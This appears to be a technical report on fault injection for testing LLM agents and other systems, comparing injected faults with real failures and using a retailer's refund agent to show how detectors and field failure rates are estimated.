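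In *Auditing Failure Attribution*, Xu and Gao (2026) confirmed that blaming every agent can earn a similar F1 score to a model's. On 600 of the runs with injected errors, this strategy scored 49.2, almost the same as GPT-4.1's 50.0. But GPT-4.1 named exactly the right set of agents in 21% of the runs, compared with 1.5% for blaming every agent.

Real runs often contain several errors too, though not in the same pattern. Kong and colleagues mention TRAIL, a collection of 148 agent runs with 841 labelled errors, an average of nearly six per run. Many of these errors may not have caused a failure. Training a detector only on runs with a single planted error doesn't teach it to distinguish harmless errors from the one that caused the failure.

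The later effects of an error can also look worse than the error itself. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (Nguyen-Thanh, Fang and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that clicked the wrong link at step 12 and spent the following steps trying to recover. A detector that scores each step separately tends to pick one of the failed recovery attempts instead of the original wrong click. Real errors can produce no visible symptoms, as in nearly all the real data-processing incidents in *DataTrace* (2026).

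### Signs that give an injected error away

A detector can also score well by recognising traces of the injection method. Xu and Gao found an extreme example in Who&When Pro, a newer collection with injected errors. One of its agents plays text games and writes out its reasoning at each step. The injection software adds an instruction at one step to cause an error and then resumes the run, but the resumed steps contain no written reasoning. In 310 of 311 runs, the reasoning stops right after the injected error, so a detector can locate the error by checking where the reasoning stops, without reading its content.

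Xu and Gao trained two small models on these runs, and both found the faulty step at least 99.7% of the time, compared with 59% for GPT-4.1. Xu and Gao then filled in the missing reasoning after the error with plausible text. The trained models' accuracy fell by between 31 and 99 percentage points, while accuracy fell by 4 points for GPT-4.1 and 9 for Claude Sonnet 5, neither of which had been trained on these runs.

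The wording of the faulty step also exposed the error. A simple classifier that read each step in isolation found the error in all 311 runs. It relied heavily on common words such as "already" and "now". Xu and Gao can't tell whether these words are traces of the injection or whether the agent stated its mistake plainly.

They also tested detectors on AFTraj, which contains both injected and natural failures. A detector has to raise its first alarm at exactly the turn where the run went wrong.

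| Detector | Trained on AFTraj runs? | Correct on 108 injected failures | Correct on 55 natural failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word counts from the current turn | Yes | 66% | 20% |
| Simple classifier using Qwen3-8B's internal activity | Yes | 78% | 31% |
| GPT-4.1 | No | 48% | 55% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | No | 64% | 55% |

The two trained detectors each scored more than 45 points lower on natural failures than on injected ones. Some of that gap may be due to the type of task, since all the coding failures were injected and most of the natural failures came from general agent tasks. Among the 68 failures on general agent tasks, the gaps shrink to 13 and 9 points and could be due to chance. A larger test on 468 such failures supports the idea that injected errors have recognisable wording. On injected errors, a classifier that used the words of each turn scored 64%, compared with 45% for one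 that used only features such as the turn's length and position. The word-based classifier did slightly worse than the other on natural errors, with 58% compared with 63%.

Before training a detector, researchers can check whether a simple classifier can tell injected runs from clean ones. *CatchBench* (2026) includes such a check, and OpenAI did something similar with its planted bugs. Small models were poor at identifying the edited code, but larger ones did better. The check is hard to interpret because a good classifier might be detecting the error itself. As a control, the retailer could have the injection software rewrite some steps without changing their meaning. If the detector flags these rewrites, it has learned the software's style.

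Monitors can also fail on natural errors for reasons unrelated to injection. *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (2026) reports 30 runs of an agent at a setting that makes its replies more random, 11 of which failed without any injected error. The monitors did no better than chance at ranking these failures above healthy runs, and they raised false alarms on 36% of healthy runs. A fixed rule worked better for one kind of failure. The rule required every sum of money the agent stated to come from a tool's reply or from arithmetic on such replies, and it raised no false alarms in 25 healthy runs. A similar rule for account numbers would not help with the wrong Maria Lopez, because the lookup tool did return her account.

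### Realistic error rates and a few real bugs

He and colleagues trained a detector in two stages to address both the rarity of bugs and the problem of unfamiliar ones. It learned first from about 147,000 functions with a planted wrong variable and the same number of correct ones, then from 626 real bugs among about 119,000 correct functions. They compared this approach with four simpler methods on a test set of 336 real bugs and 61,539 correct functions. The counts below follow from the precision and recall they reported.

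| Training | Real bugs found | Warnings | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted bugs, half the functions buggy | 119 | about 3,470 | 3% |
| Real bugs only, at a realistic rate | 0 | 0 | – |
| Planted and real bugs mixed together | 81 | about 1,430 | 6% |
| Planted bugs, then planted bugs at a realistic rate | 21 | 59 | 36% |
| Planted bugs, then real bugs at a realistic rate | 46 | 71 | 65% |

Training with a realistic error rate made the detector flag code far less often, which raised precision but meant it found only 21 bugs. Using real bugs in the second stage more than doubled that number. Training on the real bugs alone did not work, because 626 examples were too few to learn from without the first stage.

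A programmer would much rather read 71 warnings than 3,470, but the two-stage detector still misses 290 of the 336 bugs. The trade-off was better for wrong operators, where two-stage training cut warnings from about 2,490 to 413, while bugs found fell only from 241 to 216.

These gains mostly persisted outside the test set. He and colleagues ran the wrong-variable detector on 1,118 current code repositories and read 100 of its 427 warnings. They found 50 bugs, 10 cases of poor style and 40 false alarms. Of 100 warnings about wrong operators, only 6 were bugs and 80 were style issues, which the detector had learned to flag because the real training examples included them.

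A second stage with very few real failures can do harm. When He and colleagues increased the number of real bugs, precision rose each time, but recall fell at first and started to recover only at 16% to 32% of the full set, roughly 100 to 200 bugs. The retailer has an estimated 80 wrong payments a year, and its customers and accountants identified only 44 of them.

Language models can also use real bugs without retraining. In *BugScope* (2025), a model turns bug reports and altered examples into written guidelines for finding similar bugs. The tool found 88% of 33 real bugs with 86% precision. The researchers selected those bugs for the test, so precision could be lower in ordinary code. BugScope also found 184 previously unknown bugs in projects such as the Linux kernel, and developers have fixed 78 of them.

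### Errors that the model makes itself

Another way to get realistic errors is to let the model make them by accident. In *BugPilot* (2025), a coding agent adds a new feature to a program, and whenever the feature breaks an existing test, the researchers keep the result as a bug. Three models found these accidental bugs harder to fix than bugs that an agent had planted deliberately. Their difficulty is encouraging, but it doesn't show that they are typical. *SWE-at-Scale* (2026) instead learns patterns from past bug fixes and plants similar bugs in new code.

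The retailer can collect accidental errors too. In the difficult set of cases from the injection experiment, the agent failed 4% of the time with no fault injected, so a thousand such cases would yield about 40 natural failures. The step that caused each failure would be unknown, but Zhang and colleagues have a method for finding it. A language model that knows the right answer corrects one step at a time, starting with the first, and the agents replay the rest of the run after each correction. The method labels the first step whose correction makes the task succeed as the cause. A run with several independent errors may never get a label, because the task can still fail when only one of them is corrected.

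Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues leave the steps in most of their data unlabeled. They collect runs known to have failed and use a language model's internal activity to find patterns that most steps share. Steps that fit these patterns badly get a high error score. The method then passes part of each later step's score back to the earlier steps it drew on, so the failed retries that follow a wrong click raise that click's score.

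On the two parts of Who&When, this method found the step responsible for the failure in 48% and 34% of runs. StepFinder, a detector trained on artificially corrupted runs, found it in 16% and 13% when it used the same underlying model. The method in *Tracing Agentic Failure from the Flow of Success* (Yeh, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), which learns only from successful runs, found it in 17% and 10%.

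The comparison was somewhat tilted toward the new method. Its unlabelled examples came from the same collection as the test, and the researchers chose its settings using labels from another fifth of the runs. The smaller test also had only about 29 runs. Still, these advantages alone can't easily explain a threefold lead on the larger test, which suggests that unlabelled real failures can be more useful than labelled artificial ones.

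### Testing on real failures

He et al. tested their final detectors only on real bugs. Planted bugs take less work to obtain, and Allamanis et al. found that improvements on them often came with improvements on real ones. But results on the two can also conflict. In Kong et al.'s experiment, a detector trained with reinforcement learning scored 27 points lower on injected failures than one trained to copy the labels, but 3 points higher on natural failures. A developer who tested only on injected failures would have chosen the worse method for real use.

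Mixing injected and natural failures in one test doesn't solve the problem, because the proportions can determine which detector ranks first. Injected failures make up 66% of the AFTraj test, and the classifier that uses Qwen3-8B's internal activity ranks first overall. It would not rank first if injected failures made up 63% or less.

Real failures used for testing also have to stay out of training decisions. Kong and colleagues stopped training after two passes through the data because scores on Who&When fell after that point, even though scores on injected failures kept rising. This was sensible, but it makes their Who&When scores slightly optimistic. A stricter test holds back a whole field of work. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) did this by training on software and computer-use tasks and keeping scientific tasks for the test.

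With only 44 known wrong payments, the retailer should probably train on injected errors and save all 44 for testing. If the detector catches 40 of them, the 95% interval for its detection rate runs from about 78% to 97%. This interval applies to wrong payments like the ones customers or accountants noticed, and the detector may do worse on those nobody noticed.

The false-alarm rate is easier to measure because ordinary refunds are plentiful. If the detector raises no false alarms on 300,000 correct refunds, the 3/n rule puts its false-alarm rate below 1 in 100,000. In a year of 80 million refunds, that means at most about 800 false alarms and about 70 real ones, which is few enough for a clerk to check.

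## Checking injected faults against real failures

The retailer's detector was trained on injected errors, and the 44 known wrong payments are the retailer's best evidence of whether those errors resemble real ones. **Representativeness** is how closely injected faults match real ones in kind, frequency, timing and effect. How representative the faults in an experiment need to be depends on what the retailer wants to learn.

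### What has to match

Suppose a tester makes the lookup tool return a nonexistent customer with an account number of all zeros. If the agent orders the payment anyway, the retailer learns that nothing checks account numbers before money leaves, and it can add a check. But a real lookup tool is unlikely to do this, so if the agent pays 40 of 100 such accounts, the retailer can't use that 40% to estimate how often customers lose money.

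| Purpose of the experiment | What has to resemble real faults |
|---|---|
| Finding a missing safeguard | Nothing, provided some real fault could get through the same gap |
| Measuring how often the agent survives one kind of fault | The kind, including any clues that would let the agent notice it |
| Measuring how errors spread | The kind and the timing, because errors that arrive together can do more harm |
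| Estimating a failure rate in use | Kind, frequency, timing and effect |

An injected fault can match real failures in one respect but not in another. Giving the refund agent the record of someone with the same name is a realistic kind of fault, but an injector that spreads these faults evenly over the year would not reproduce the cluster in the week after the database merger. Researchers have mostly compared the kinds and effects of injected and real faults, because comparing their frequency and timing requires field records.

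### Real bugs with no planted counterpart

Faults injected into ordinary software are usually small changes to the code, such as replacing a > with a <. Just, Jalali and colleagues (2014), in *Are Mutants a Valid Substitute for Real Faults in Software Testing?*, collected 357 real bugs from five Java programs and planted about 230,000 small faults in the repaired versions.

For each bug, Just and colleagues took the developers' tests from before and after someone added a test that exposes the bug. They then checked whether the new test also caught planted faults that the old tests had missed. If it did, a developer trying to catch every planted fault would have had a reason to write a test like it. The new test caught additional planted faults for 262 bugs, or 73%. The researchers examined the other 95 bugs to find out why the new test didn't.

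| Why no planted fault matched | Bugs | Example of the real bug |
|---|---|---|
| The tool's version of a planted fault was too narrow | 25 | Two arguments in the wrong order |
| The tool lacked this kind of planted fault | 7 | A missing step that makes text safe to display |
| No simple change could imitate the bug | 63 | An algorithm that was wrong from the start |

The 73% somewhat overstates how often the planted faults resembled the bug, because a new test often catches extra planted faults just by running code that no other test had run. Tests that ran new code caught 28 extra planted faults on average, compared with 2 for tests that didn't. Only 59% of the tests that ran no new code caught any extra planted faults, and that figure is a better guide to the resemblance.

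The selection of bugs probably also improved the match between injected and real faults. Just and colleagues started with 1,179 bug fixes and kept those they could compile, reproduce with a test and separate from other changes. A bug that appears only under heavy load would have dropped out early, and such a bug is also hard to imitate with a one-line change.

The refund agent can have bugs like those 63. For example, its instructions might tell it to search by name when it should search by customer number, which is a design fault. Injecting wrong records one at a time would show how the agent handles the consequences, but the list of injected faults would not include the bad instruction.

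Older injection tools missed even more. *On the Emulation of Software Faults by Software Fault Injection* (Madeira, Costa and Vieira, 2000) found that one of them, Xception, could not imitate about 44% of real software faults.

### Planted bugs that any test would catch

A list of injected faults can include every kind of real bug and still consist mostly of unrealistic ones. The bugs that matter in use are **residual faults**, which survive testing and reach customers. If the developers' ordinary tests always catch an injected fault, a real bug like it would rarely reach customers.

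*On Fault Representativeness of Software Fault Injection* (2013) applied this standard in more than 3.8 million experiments on three real systems. The injected faults were modelled on common programming mistakes, such as leaving out a function call, but existing tests consistently detected as many as 72% of them. The share varied between files and functions, so a fault's realism depended on its location as well as its type. The researchers proposed using a classifier to remove unrealistic faults automatically.

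The same group had found a much smaller share in an earlier study, *Representativeness Analysis of Injected Software Faults in Complex Software* (Natella, Cotroneo and colleagues, 2010). They planted over 40,000 faults in a database system and judged that 15% would not realistically escape testing. The gap between 15% and 72% suggests that a team has to measure this share on its own software.

Planted faults can also be too hard to find. Andrews (2005) found that automatically generated faults resembled real ones, but that faults planted by hand seemed harder to detect. That evidence is thin because, as Just and colleagues point out, only one program in the study contained real faults (38 of them). They also note that two researchers who repeated the work with another tool found only a weak correlation between catching planted faults and catching real ones.

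The retailer can apply the residual-fault test easily. If the lookup tool returned nothing on every call, somebody would notice within minutes of release. That fault is worth injecting once to see whether the agent stops safely, but it doesn't belong in an estimate of wrong payments over a year.

### Similar failure counts, different damage

One possible solution is to plant only real residual bugs. *PyResBugs* (2025) contains 5,007 such bugs from Python projects, each paired with the corrected code. In *Beyond Fixed Fault Models* (2026), De Rosa, Liguori and Cotroneo trained versions of two language models, DeepSeek and Qwen, on this collection and had them plant new bugs in OpenStack, an open-source cloud platform. They compared the results with those of ProFIPy, which plants bugs by fixed rules.

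All three injectors had planted a bug in the same 37 functions. Of these functions, 20 belonged to the service that runs virtual computers.

| Outcome | ProFIPy | DeepSeek | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any visible failure, 37 functions | 19 | 18 | 22 |
| Service crashes at start-up, 20 functions | 1 | 6 | 5 |
| Operation reports success but the result is unusable, 20 functions | 7 | 2 | 4 |

The three injectors differ in ways that the first row doesn't show. A crash at start-up is obvious, but a false report of success can go unnoticed for weeks, like a refund to the wrong Maria Lopez. De Rosa and colleagues caught the false successes only because they also checked the result directly, for example by writing to a new storage volume and reading the data back.

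The start-up crashes are surprising because the models were trained on residual bugs, and a bug that stops a service from starting would hardly survive a developer's first test. Training an injector on real bugs evidently doesn't guarantee that the bugs it plants will be realistic. The models often rewrote several lines, which was more likely to break the service immediately than ProFIPy's typical change to one expression or statement.

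The two language models' bugs produced the same type of outcome in only 55% of the 20 functions, but spread equally far in 80%. How far the damage spreads may therefore depend more on a fault's location than on its exact form. That would help the retailer, because it often knows which tool failed but not exactly how.

These samples are small. In DeepSeek's full set for this service, 6 of the 21 bugs caused start-up crashes, and the 95% interval for that share runs from 14% to 50%. De Rosa and colleagues also compared the injectors only with one another. Deciding which injector is closest to reality would require a record of the failures that real OpenStack bugs caused.

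### Faults planted before and after training

A neural network can go wrong because of its code, its training data or the weights it learned. *An Empirical Study of the Realism of Mutants in Deep Learning* (Ahmed, Makedonski and Grabowski, 2025) compares faults planted by two methods with documented bugs from four public collections. The first method changes the data or the training program, for example by mislabelling some examples, and then trains the network. The second alters a trained network, for example by changing some of its weights.

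Training is partly random, so the researchers trained each version several times. For every test input, they recorded how often the correct network got it right and the faulty one got it wrong. They then measured two kinds of agreement. Suppose a real bug causes wrong answers on 100 test images and a planted fault causes them on 40, of which 36 are the same. Then 90% of the images that expose the planted fault also expose the real bug. But the overlap is only 36 of the 104 images that expose either one, or 35%, because the planted fault misses 64 of the images that expose the real bug.

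Faults planted before training agreed with the real bugs significantly better on both measures. The advantage held across individual kinds of planted fault, so it isn't due to a few good ones. Planting before training is much slower because every fault requires retraining the network. In an earlier comparison, a tool that alters finished networks produced faults about 61 times as fast.

This result ranks the two methods but doesn't show whether either is close enough for a particular use. Real bugs often combine several mistakes, while each planted fault in the slower method contains only one. Ahmed and colleagues also left out bugs that crash the program and bugs they couldn't reproduce. An earlier team could reproduce only about 3% of the neural-network bugs reported on GitHub and Stack Overflow.

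Changing a weight in a finished network is therefore a doubtful way to simulate a training mistake, though it may still be a good way to simulate a hardware fault such as a damaged memory chip.

### Fifteen machines with real hardware faults

Hardware sometimes calculates a wrong answer without any warning, which engineers call **silent data corruption**. Experimenters usually study it by flipping bits. According to *TrainSDC* (2026), the large injection campaigns on language-model training use transient faults, which occur once and disappear.

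Ma, Pei and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training*, studied real hardware faults. A cloud provider lent them 15 machines that had failed its tests because they produced silent errors. They paired each with a healthy machine and trained identical models on both. Healthy machines all gave exactly the same results, so any difference within a pair came from the faulty hardware. After each block of calculations, the researchers counted the wrong values and replaced them with the right ones so that errors could not build up.

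They did not inject bit flips for comparison, but their measurements are very different from what independent random flips would produce.

| | Independent random flips | The 15 machines |
|---|---|---|
| Differences between machines | None | From no wrong values to 2.9% of values in one type of calculation |
| Timing | Scattered at a steady rate | Bursts, with no errors most of the time |
| Effect of workload | None | One machine made far fewer errors when monitoring slowed it down |

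An injector set to the average error rate would not match any of the 15 machines, because their rates differed so much. In the forward pass of the model's attention layers, an average of about 0.2% of values were wrong, but two machines accounted for 99.9% of that average, and none of the 15 had an error rate near 0.2%.

The choice of safeguard depends partly on whether an error recurs. Repeating a calculation on the same machine will catch a one-off bit flip, but a defective chip may make the same mistake twice. Ma and colleagues suggest having a second machine repeat selected work. They also tried a checksum, a quick arithmetic test meant to reveal wrong results, but it raised frequent alarms on only one of the 15 machines. They ran that test at a higher numerical precision than the other experiments, so the machines may have made fewer errors.

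Monitoring may suppress the faults being studied. One machine made errors very rarely over more than 4,000 training steps while the researchers checked every block. When they checked only once per step, it made errors at every step. The extra checks had probably reduced the load that triggered the fault. Heavy logging could similarly slow the refund agent enough to hide a fault that appears only when requests come in quickly.

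Most of the errors did little visible harm. During training from scratch, the usual measure of progress looked almost identical on faulty and healthy machines, although the models' weights diverged. But when the researchers adapted an existing model to answer questions, the model's error on one machine jumped suddenly near the end of a run, and the resulting model got every test question wrong.

The 15 machines show what real faults look like but not how common those faults are, because the provider selected machines that had failed. Estimating frequency requires operating records. Ma and colleagues cite Meta's report of six interruptions from silent corruption in 54 days of training Llama 3 on about 16,000 chips, which is roughly one per 144,000 chip-days, not counting corruption that nobody noticed.

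Researchers can still use injection to answer questions that they can't answer with 15 borrowed machines. In the *TrainSDC* experiments, faults in one part of the attention calculation did more lasting damage, while faults elsewhere caused larger but briefer disturbances. Some researchers now also time the faults more realistically. *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* (2026) reports injecting intermittent faults into models of up to 1.3 billion parameters on a single chip.

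### Checking a driving simulator on a test track

Piazzoni and colleagues fitted a model of a self-driving car's perception errors to recorded data. They consider the model valid only if the car behaves with it as it would with the original sensors and perception software. If the original sensors are simulated, researchers can compare the car's behavior with each version in the same simulator. If the model comes from real recordings, a proper comparison requires physical tests. Comparing the size and distribution of the simulated and real errors is easier, but Piazzoni and colleagues consider it less effective.

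In one of their own experiments, a pedestrian stepped out in front of a car that relied on a camera. The car came within a metre of the pedestrian in 99.2% of 500 simulated runs. With lidar, it never did. The camera-based system detected the pedestrian about as often as the lidar-based one, but it put the pedestrian in the wrong place, so the car didn't foresee a collision. Comparing only detection rates would have made the two systems look about equal.

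The duration of errors needs checking too. In the model, whether the car detects an object depends on whether it detected it a moment earlier, and the probabilities vary with the object's position and how much of it is visible. If a missed pedestrian stays missed at the next moment with probability 0.8, the average spell of misses lasts 1/(1 − 0.8) = 5 moments, and about 11% of spells last longer than ten. An engineer can check whether the share of long spells is similar in recordings that were not used to fit the model. These recordings had labels only twice a second, so spells shorter than half a second might not show up.

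Track tests can check a prediction of frequent failure in far fewer runs than a prediction of rare failure. If the camera result is right, three runs with a dummy pedestrian have only about a 2% chance of including a safe pass, so a single safe pass would cast serious doubt on the simulation. Three safe passes with lidar would prove very little, because a car that failed 63% of the time would still pass all three 5% of the time. Confirming the simulated lidar result to the same precision would take another 500 runs.

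### Tool faults and deployment logs

For language-model agents, the natural comparison would be between injected tool faults and the faults in a deployed agent's logs. Pan and colleagues describe recent agent experiments as controlled tests that mostly use simulated tasks or invented faults. They argue that field observations must confirm the mechanisms seen in these experiments before anyone uses them to estimate a failure rate. No public repository of such field records exists yet.

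The study of MCP faults came closer to real failures than most because it based its mix of faults on public incident reports. But developers are more likely to report a fault that stopped work than one that quietly returned the wrong customer, so the mix in the reports can differ from the mix that occurs in use.

Companies that run agents can use their own logs instead of waiting for a public repository. The retailer has about 17,500 bad lookups a year, far more than it has failures. The agent detects nearly all of these faults, so its log should contain thousands of real bad records to compare with the invented ones. The retailer could check, for instance, how often the real records include an email address or how many arrive in the same hour.

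However, the agent noticed these bad records. The few others that led to wrong payments were probably more convincing, so an injector modelled only on the records the agent noticed would make the test too easy. The retailer has to use its real failures to model the more convincing ones.

### Holding back real failures

The retailer could use all 44 known wrong payments both to test its detector and to check its list of injected faults if nobody changed the list afterwards. But it will probably want to change the list, so it should split the payments at random, say 20 for checking the list and 24 for testing the detector, and proceed as follows.

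1. **Fix the fault list first.** Whoever writes it should not have seen the 20 failures. Otherwise the list will match them because its author copied them.
2. **Find the cause of each failure.** Someone reads the agent's log and writes down which component went wrong and what it returned.
3. **Ask whether the injector would have produced it.** Two people should decide separately, using a rule they set in advance. "A tool returned wrong data" is so broad that it matches almost everything. A better rule is that a safeguard against the injected fault would also have stopped the real one.
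4. **Compare effects.** The retailer injects the matching fault into a copy of the same case and checks whether the agent makes the same mistake, for a similar amount, with as little warning.
5. **Compare timing.** It marks the 20 failures on a calendar and looks for clusters.
6. **Record the kinds missed,** and add them to the list for the next round of testing.

The results might look like this:

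| Cause of the wrong payment | Failures | On the fault list? |
|---|---|---|
| The lookup tool returned a namesake | 11 | Yes |
| The agent used saved bank details that were out of date | 6 | Yes |
| A clerk had merged two customers' records | 2 | No |
| The payment system swapped two refunds during a retry | 1 | No |

The last two rows are the most useful result of the exercise. Comparing the order with the customer's file cannot catch a merged record, because the order and the file now both point to the wrong person. The retailer can start injecting merged records the same day.

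An injected fault can have the same cause as a real failure and still affect the agent differently. Suppose 9 of the 11 real namesake records had no email address, while the injected ones nearly always had one that didn't match the order. The mismatched address would give the agent a clue in the test that it usually lacked in real use, so more of the injected records should have no email address.

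Twenty failures are enough to reveal strong clustering, but milder clustering could easily go unnoticed. If the failures were independent and equally likely to occur at any time in a year, the chance of some month having nine or more would be about 1 in 6,000. If nine did occur in the month after the database merger, the injector should also deliver faults in bursts.

### How little 20 failures can establish

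Suppose the result had been perfect, with every one of the 20 failures on the list. If a share q of real failures belongs to missing kinds, the chance of seeing none of them in 20 independent failures is (1 − q)²⁰. Setting this to 5% gives

q = 1 − 0.05^(1/20) ≈ 0.14.

Up to about 14% of failures, or about 11 of 80 wrong payments a year, could therefore still be of kinds that nobody injects. This limit rises quickly if any of the real failures checked match no injected fault.

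| Failures of missing kinds, out of 20 | Best estimate | 95% upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 14% |
| 1 | 5% | 22% |
| 2 | 10% | 28% |
| 3, as in the example | 15% | 34% |

Clustered failures weaken the evidence further. If nine of the 20 came from the same database merger, they count as little more than one independent failure. That leaves about 12 independent failures, and a perfect result on those would be consistent with an error rate of up to 22%.

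Lowering the limit to 5% requires 59 independent failures with none missed, and lowering it to 1% requires 299. At 44 known wrong payments a year, the retailer would need about 16 months for the first and nearly seven years for the second. By then it would be running a different agent with different tools. Pan and colleagues want engineers to retest the affected parts after any change to a model, prompt or tool, and a new lookup tool may introduce new kinds of fault.

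The mix of causes is just as uncertain. Namesakes account for 11 of the 20 failures, or 55%, but the 95% interval runs from about 32% to 77%. A retailer that weights its injected faults by this mix will carry that uncertainty into any failure rate it calculates.

All these limits apply to failures that somebody noticed. If a refund goes astray but the customer never finds out and the accounts look normal, the failure and its cause will be missing from the 44. Wrong payments are too rare for random checks to find them, so the retailer should select the refunds most likely to contain a hidden mistake, such as those to customers whose records a clerk has merged, and trace them to the receiving bank account.

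## Inferring field reliability from injection results

Injecting a fault, however realistic, only shows how often the agent fails once that fault has occurred. The failure rate in use also depends on how often each fault occurs, which has to come from field records. The two combine as

failure rate = Σ fᵢcᵢ,

where fᵢ is the field rate of fault i and cᵢ is its conditional failure probability. Popov and Strigini (2010), in *Assessing asymmetric fault-tolerant software*, describe this conversion and call it "generally invalid" when the system moves to conditions unlike those of the experiment.

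### Three faults at a smaller retailer

Suppose a smaller retailer is about to launch its own refund agent. Its clerks have handled 500,000 refunds using the same lookup tool and customer files that the agent will use. At ten refunds an hour, the agent would need 50,000 task-hours to handle that many. The clerks logged 100 lookups that returned a different customer with the same name, 25 sets of out-of-date bank details and one file that wrongly merged two customers. The retailer then injects each type of fault into 300 test cases.

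| Fault | Field rate per 1,000 task-hours | Wrong payments in 300 injections | Conditional failure probability | Failures per 1,000 task-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Namesake's record | 2 | 3 | 1% | 0.020 |
| Out-of-date bank details | 0.5 | 30 | 10% | 0.050 |
| Merged customer file | 0.02 | 240 | 80% | 0.016 |
| Total | 2.52 | | | 0.086 |

The estimate is one wrong payment about every 11,600 task-hours. Out-of-date bank details cause more than half of the failures, although they are neither the most common fault nor the most dangerous one.

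Pooling the injections instead would give a failure rate nearly nine times too high, because merged files made up a third of the injections but make up less than 1% of real faults. The agent failed in 273 of the 900 injections, or 30%, and 30% of 2.52 faults per 1,000 task-hours is 0.76 failures per 1,000 task-hours.

The field rate and the conditional probability must also refer to the same event. After a clerk merges two customers' files once, the agent receives a bad record every time either customer asks for a refund, so the retailer has to count bad records received rather than merges.

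Random bit flips in memory chips suit the formula best, because large field studies have measured how often they happen. Schirmeier, Borchert and Spinczyk (2015), in *Avoiding Pitfalls in Fault-Injection Based Comparison of Program Susceptibility to Soft Errors*, average three such studies to get a rate of 0.057 flips per billion hours per million bits. Their injections into one small test program imply that, at any moment, about 900 bits would cause a failure if flipped. The program would therefore fail from bit flips about once in 19 trillion hours of continuous running.

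Popov and Strigini also accept that results from radiation experiments can apply to the field. An experimenter can expose a computer to a stronger beam with the same mix of particles, which produces the same kinds of faults faster. No one has an equivalent way to speed up errors in customer records.

### Wrong frequencies and missing faults

Clerks can easily overlook merged files. If they noticed only one in ten, the true rate is 0.2 per 1,000 task-hours and the agent's failure rate is 0.23 instead of 0.086, but the injection results would be the same.

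More logging would help, but slowly, because measuring a rate of 0.02 per 1,000 task-hours to within 20% requires about 96 occurrences, which would take about 4.8 million task-hours to observe.

The list of faults may also be incomplete. Suppose the payment system sometimes times out after sending the money, and the agent pays again. If this happens 0.1 times per 1,000 task-hours and the customer always gets paid twice, the failure rate rises to 0.186, more than double the original estimate. The retailer never injected a timeout, so this problem doesn't appear in its results.

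Published agent tests don't supply the missing frequencies. *ReliabilityBench* sets the probabilities of its fault types so that they add up to a chosen level. *Self-Healing Agentic Orchestrators for Reliable Tool-Augmented Large Language Model Systems* (2026) injects faults at 10% to 50% of the eligible tool steps. At the smaller retailer, about one refund in 4,000 meets a listed fault, so even the 10% level would be about 400 times too frequent for refunds with a single lookup. Longer tasks also meet more faults under this scheme, and at the 10% level a task with ten eligible steps has a 65% chance of at least one.

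It helps to measure how often faults hit a part separately from how well the part tolerates them. *RTL Fault Injection of a Deployed Graph Neural Network Trigger* (Sotiropoulos, Neu et al., 2026) does this for a neural network that selects which particle collisions the Belle II physics experiment records. Radiation from the collisions can flip bits in the network's circuits. One set of simulations injected faults into each of four stages in proportion to its number of signals, and another injected faults into every stage at the same rate.

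One of the four stages has under 3% of the signals. In the proportional test it averaged 509 microseconds before failing, compared with 130 to 236 for the other three. At equal fault rates it averaged 148 microseconds, compared with 103 to 142 for the others, so it had seemed much more reliable mainly because it was small. Sotiropoulos and colleagues injected faults far more often than real radiation would cause them, and they claim to have measured only relative reliability.

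### Faults that occur together

The formula adds up faults as if they never occurred together. If namesakes and out-of-date bank details were independent, they would coincide in about one in 100 million refunds, which is rare enough for the retailer to ignore. But a botched database update could cause both, so they may coincide more often than that.

Suppose a tenth of the out-of-date details arrive with a namesake's record, and the agent pays the wrong person in 90% of those cases because it has no correct information to compare. These paired faults add 0.05 × 0.9 = 0.045 failures per 1,000 task-hours. With those faults removed from the single-fault counts, the total is about 0.126, nearly 50% higher than the original estimate.

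The retailer can inject the pair to find the 90%, but it still needs field records to know how often pairs occur. Testing every pair soon becomes a lot of work, since 20 faults make 190 pairs. Faults that share a cause, such as the same database, are a sensible place to start.

Errors in car sensors can also cluster in time. Berk, Kroll and colleagues (2017), in *Bayesian Test Design for Reliability Assessments of Safety-Relevant Environment Sensors*, point out that a low sun or a burst of rain can blind a sensor for several measurements in a row, so assuming independent errors makes runs of errors look rarer than they are.

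Heavy injection can also cause the opposite mistake, overestimating the failure rate. When faults were injected every 1.8 microseconds, the complete Belle II design failed after an average of about 60 faults. Real faults would arrive much further apart, and the design might recover from one before the next. If a failure requires two faults to overlap, injecting faults at a thousand times their real rate makes overlaps a million times as common. Dividing the measured failure rate by a thousand would then give an estimate a thousand times too high.

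### A different mix of customers

The 10% for out-of-date bank details is an average over the test cases. Suppose a tenth of those cases involve customers who recently changed banks, and the agent pays the wrong account in 55% of these and 5% of the rest. The average is then 10%.

In real use, though, out-of-date details occur mostly among customers who have changed banks. If those customers account for 80% of occurrences, the conditional failure probability is 0.8 × 55% + 0.2 × 5% = 45%, and the agent's total failure rate is 0.26 per 1,000 task-hours.

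Across types of request, the correct calculation is

average of (f × c) = average f × average c + covariance of f and c.

The covariance is positive when faults are most common in the requests that the agent handles worst. Popov and Strigini derive a similar term for software with an automatic checker. They note that its sign is usually unknown, so leaving the term out doesn't give a cautious bound. The retailer can avoid the problem by injecting each fault into the kinds of request where it really occurs.

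The mix can also change after the test. If a local bank closes, many more customers will have new accounts, and both f and c will rise. Popov and Strigini show that a change in the requests or the faults can in principle move a conditional failure probability anywhere between 0 and 1. They think the extremes are unlikely, but say that anyone who uses an estimate under new conditions should argue how large the error might be.

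### A new version, or one tuned to the test

A new model can improve on one fault and get worse on another. If it halves the failures from namesakes to 0.5% but doubles those from out-of-date details to 20%, the overall rate rises from 0.086 to 0.126. A retailer that retested only the most common fault would see only the improvement. The new version may also make more lookups per refund, which would raise the field rates too.

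An agent is harder to assess once developers have tuned it to pass the injected tests. Suppose they adjust its instructions until all three conditional probabilities fall to a tenth of their old values. The formula now gives 0.0086 failures per 1,000 task-hours. If the new instructions only help the agent spot the fake email addresses in the injected records, its real failure rate is still 0.086. The final test therefore needs injected records made in a different way from those used for tuning.

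### Weighting the injections

The retailer can inject faults in whatever mix is convenient and afterwards correct for how that mix differs from the real one, a method called **importance sampling**. If a type of fault makes up a share p of real faults and a share g of injections, each result from that type gets the weight p/g.

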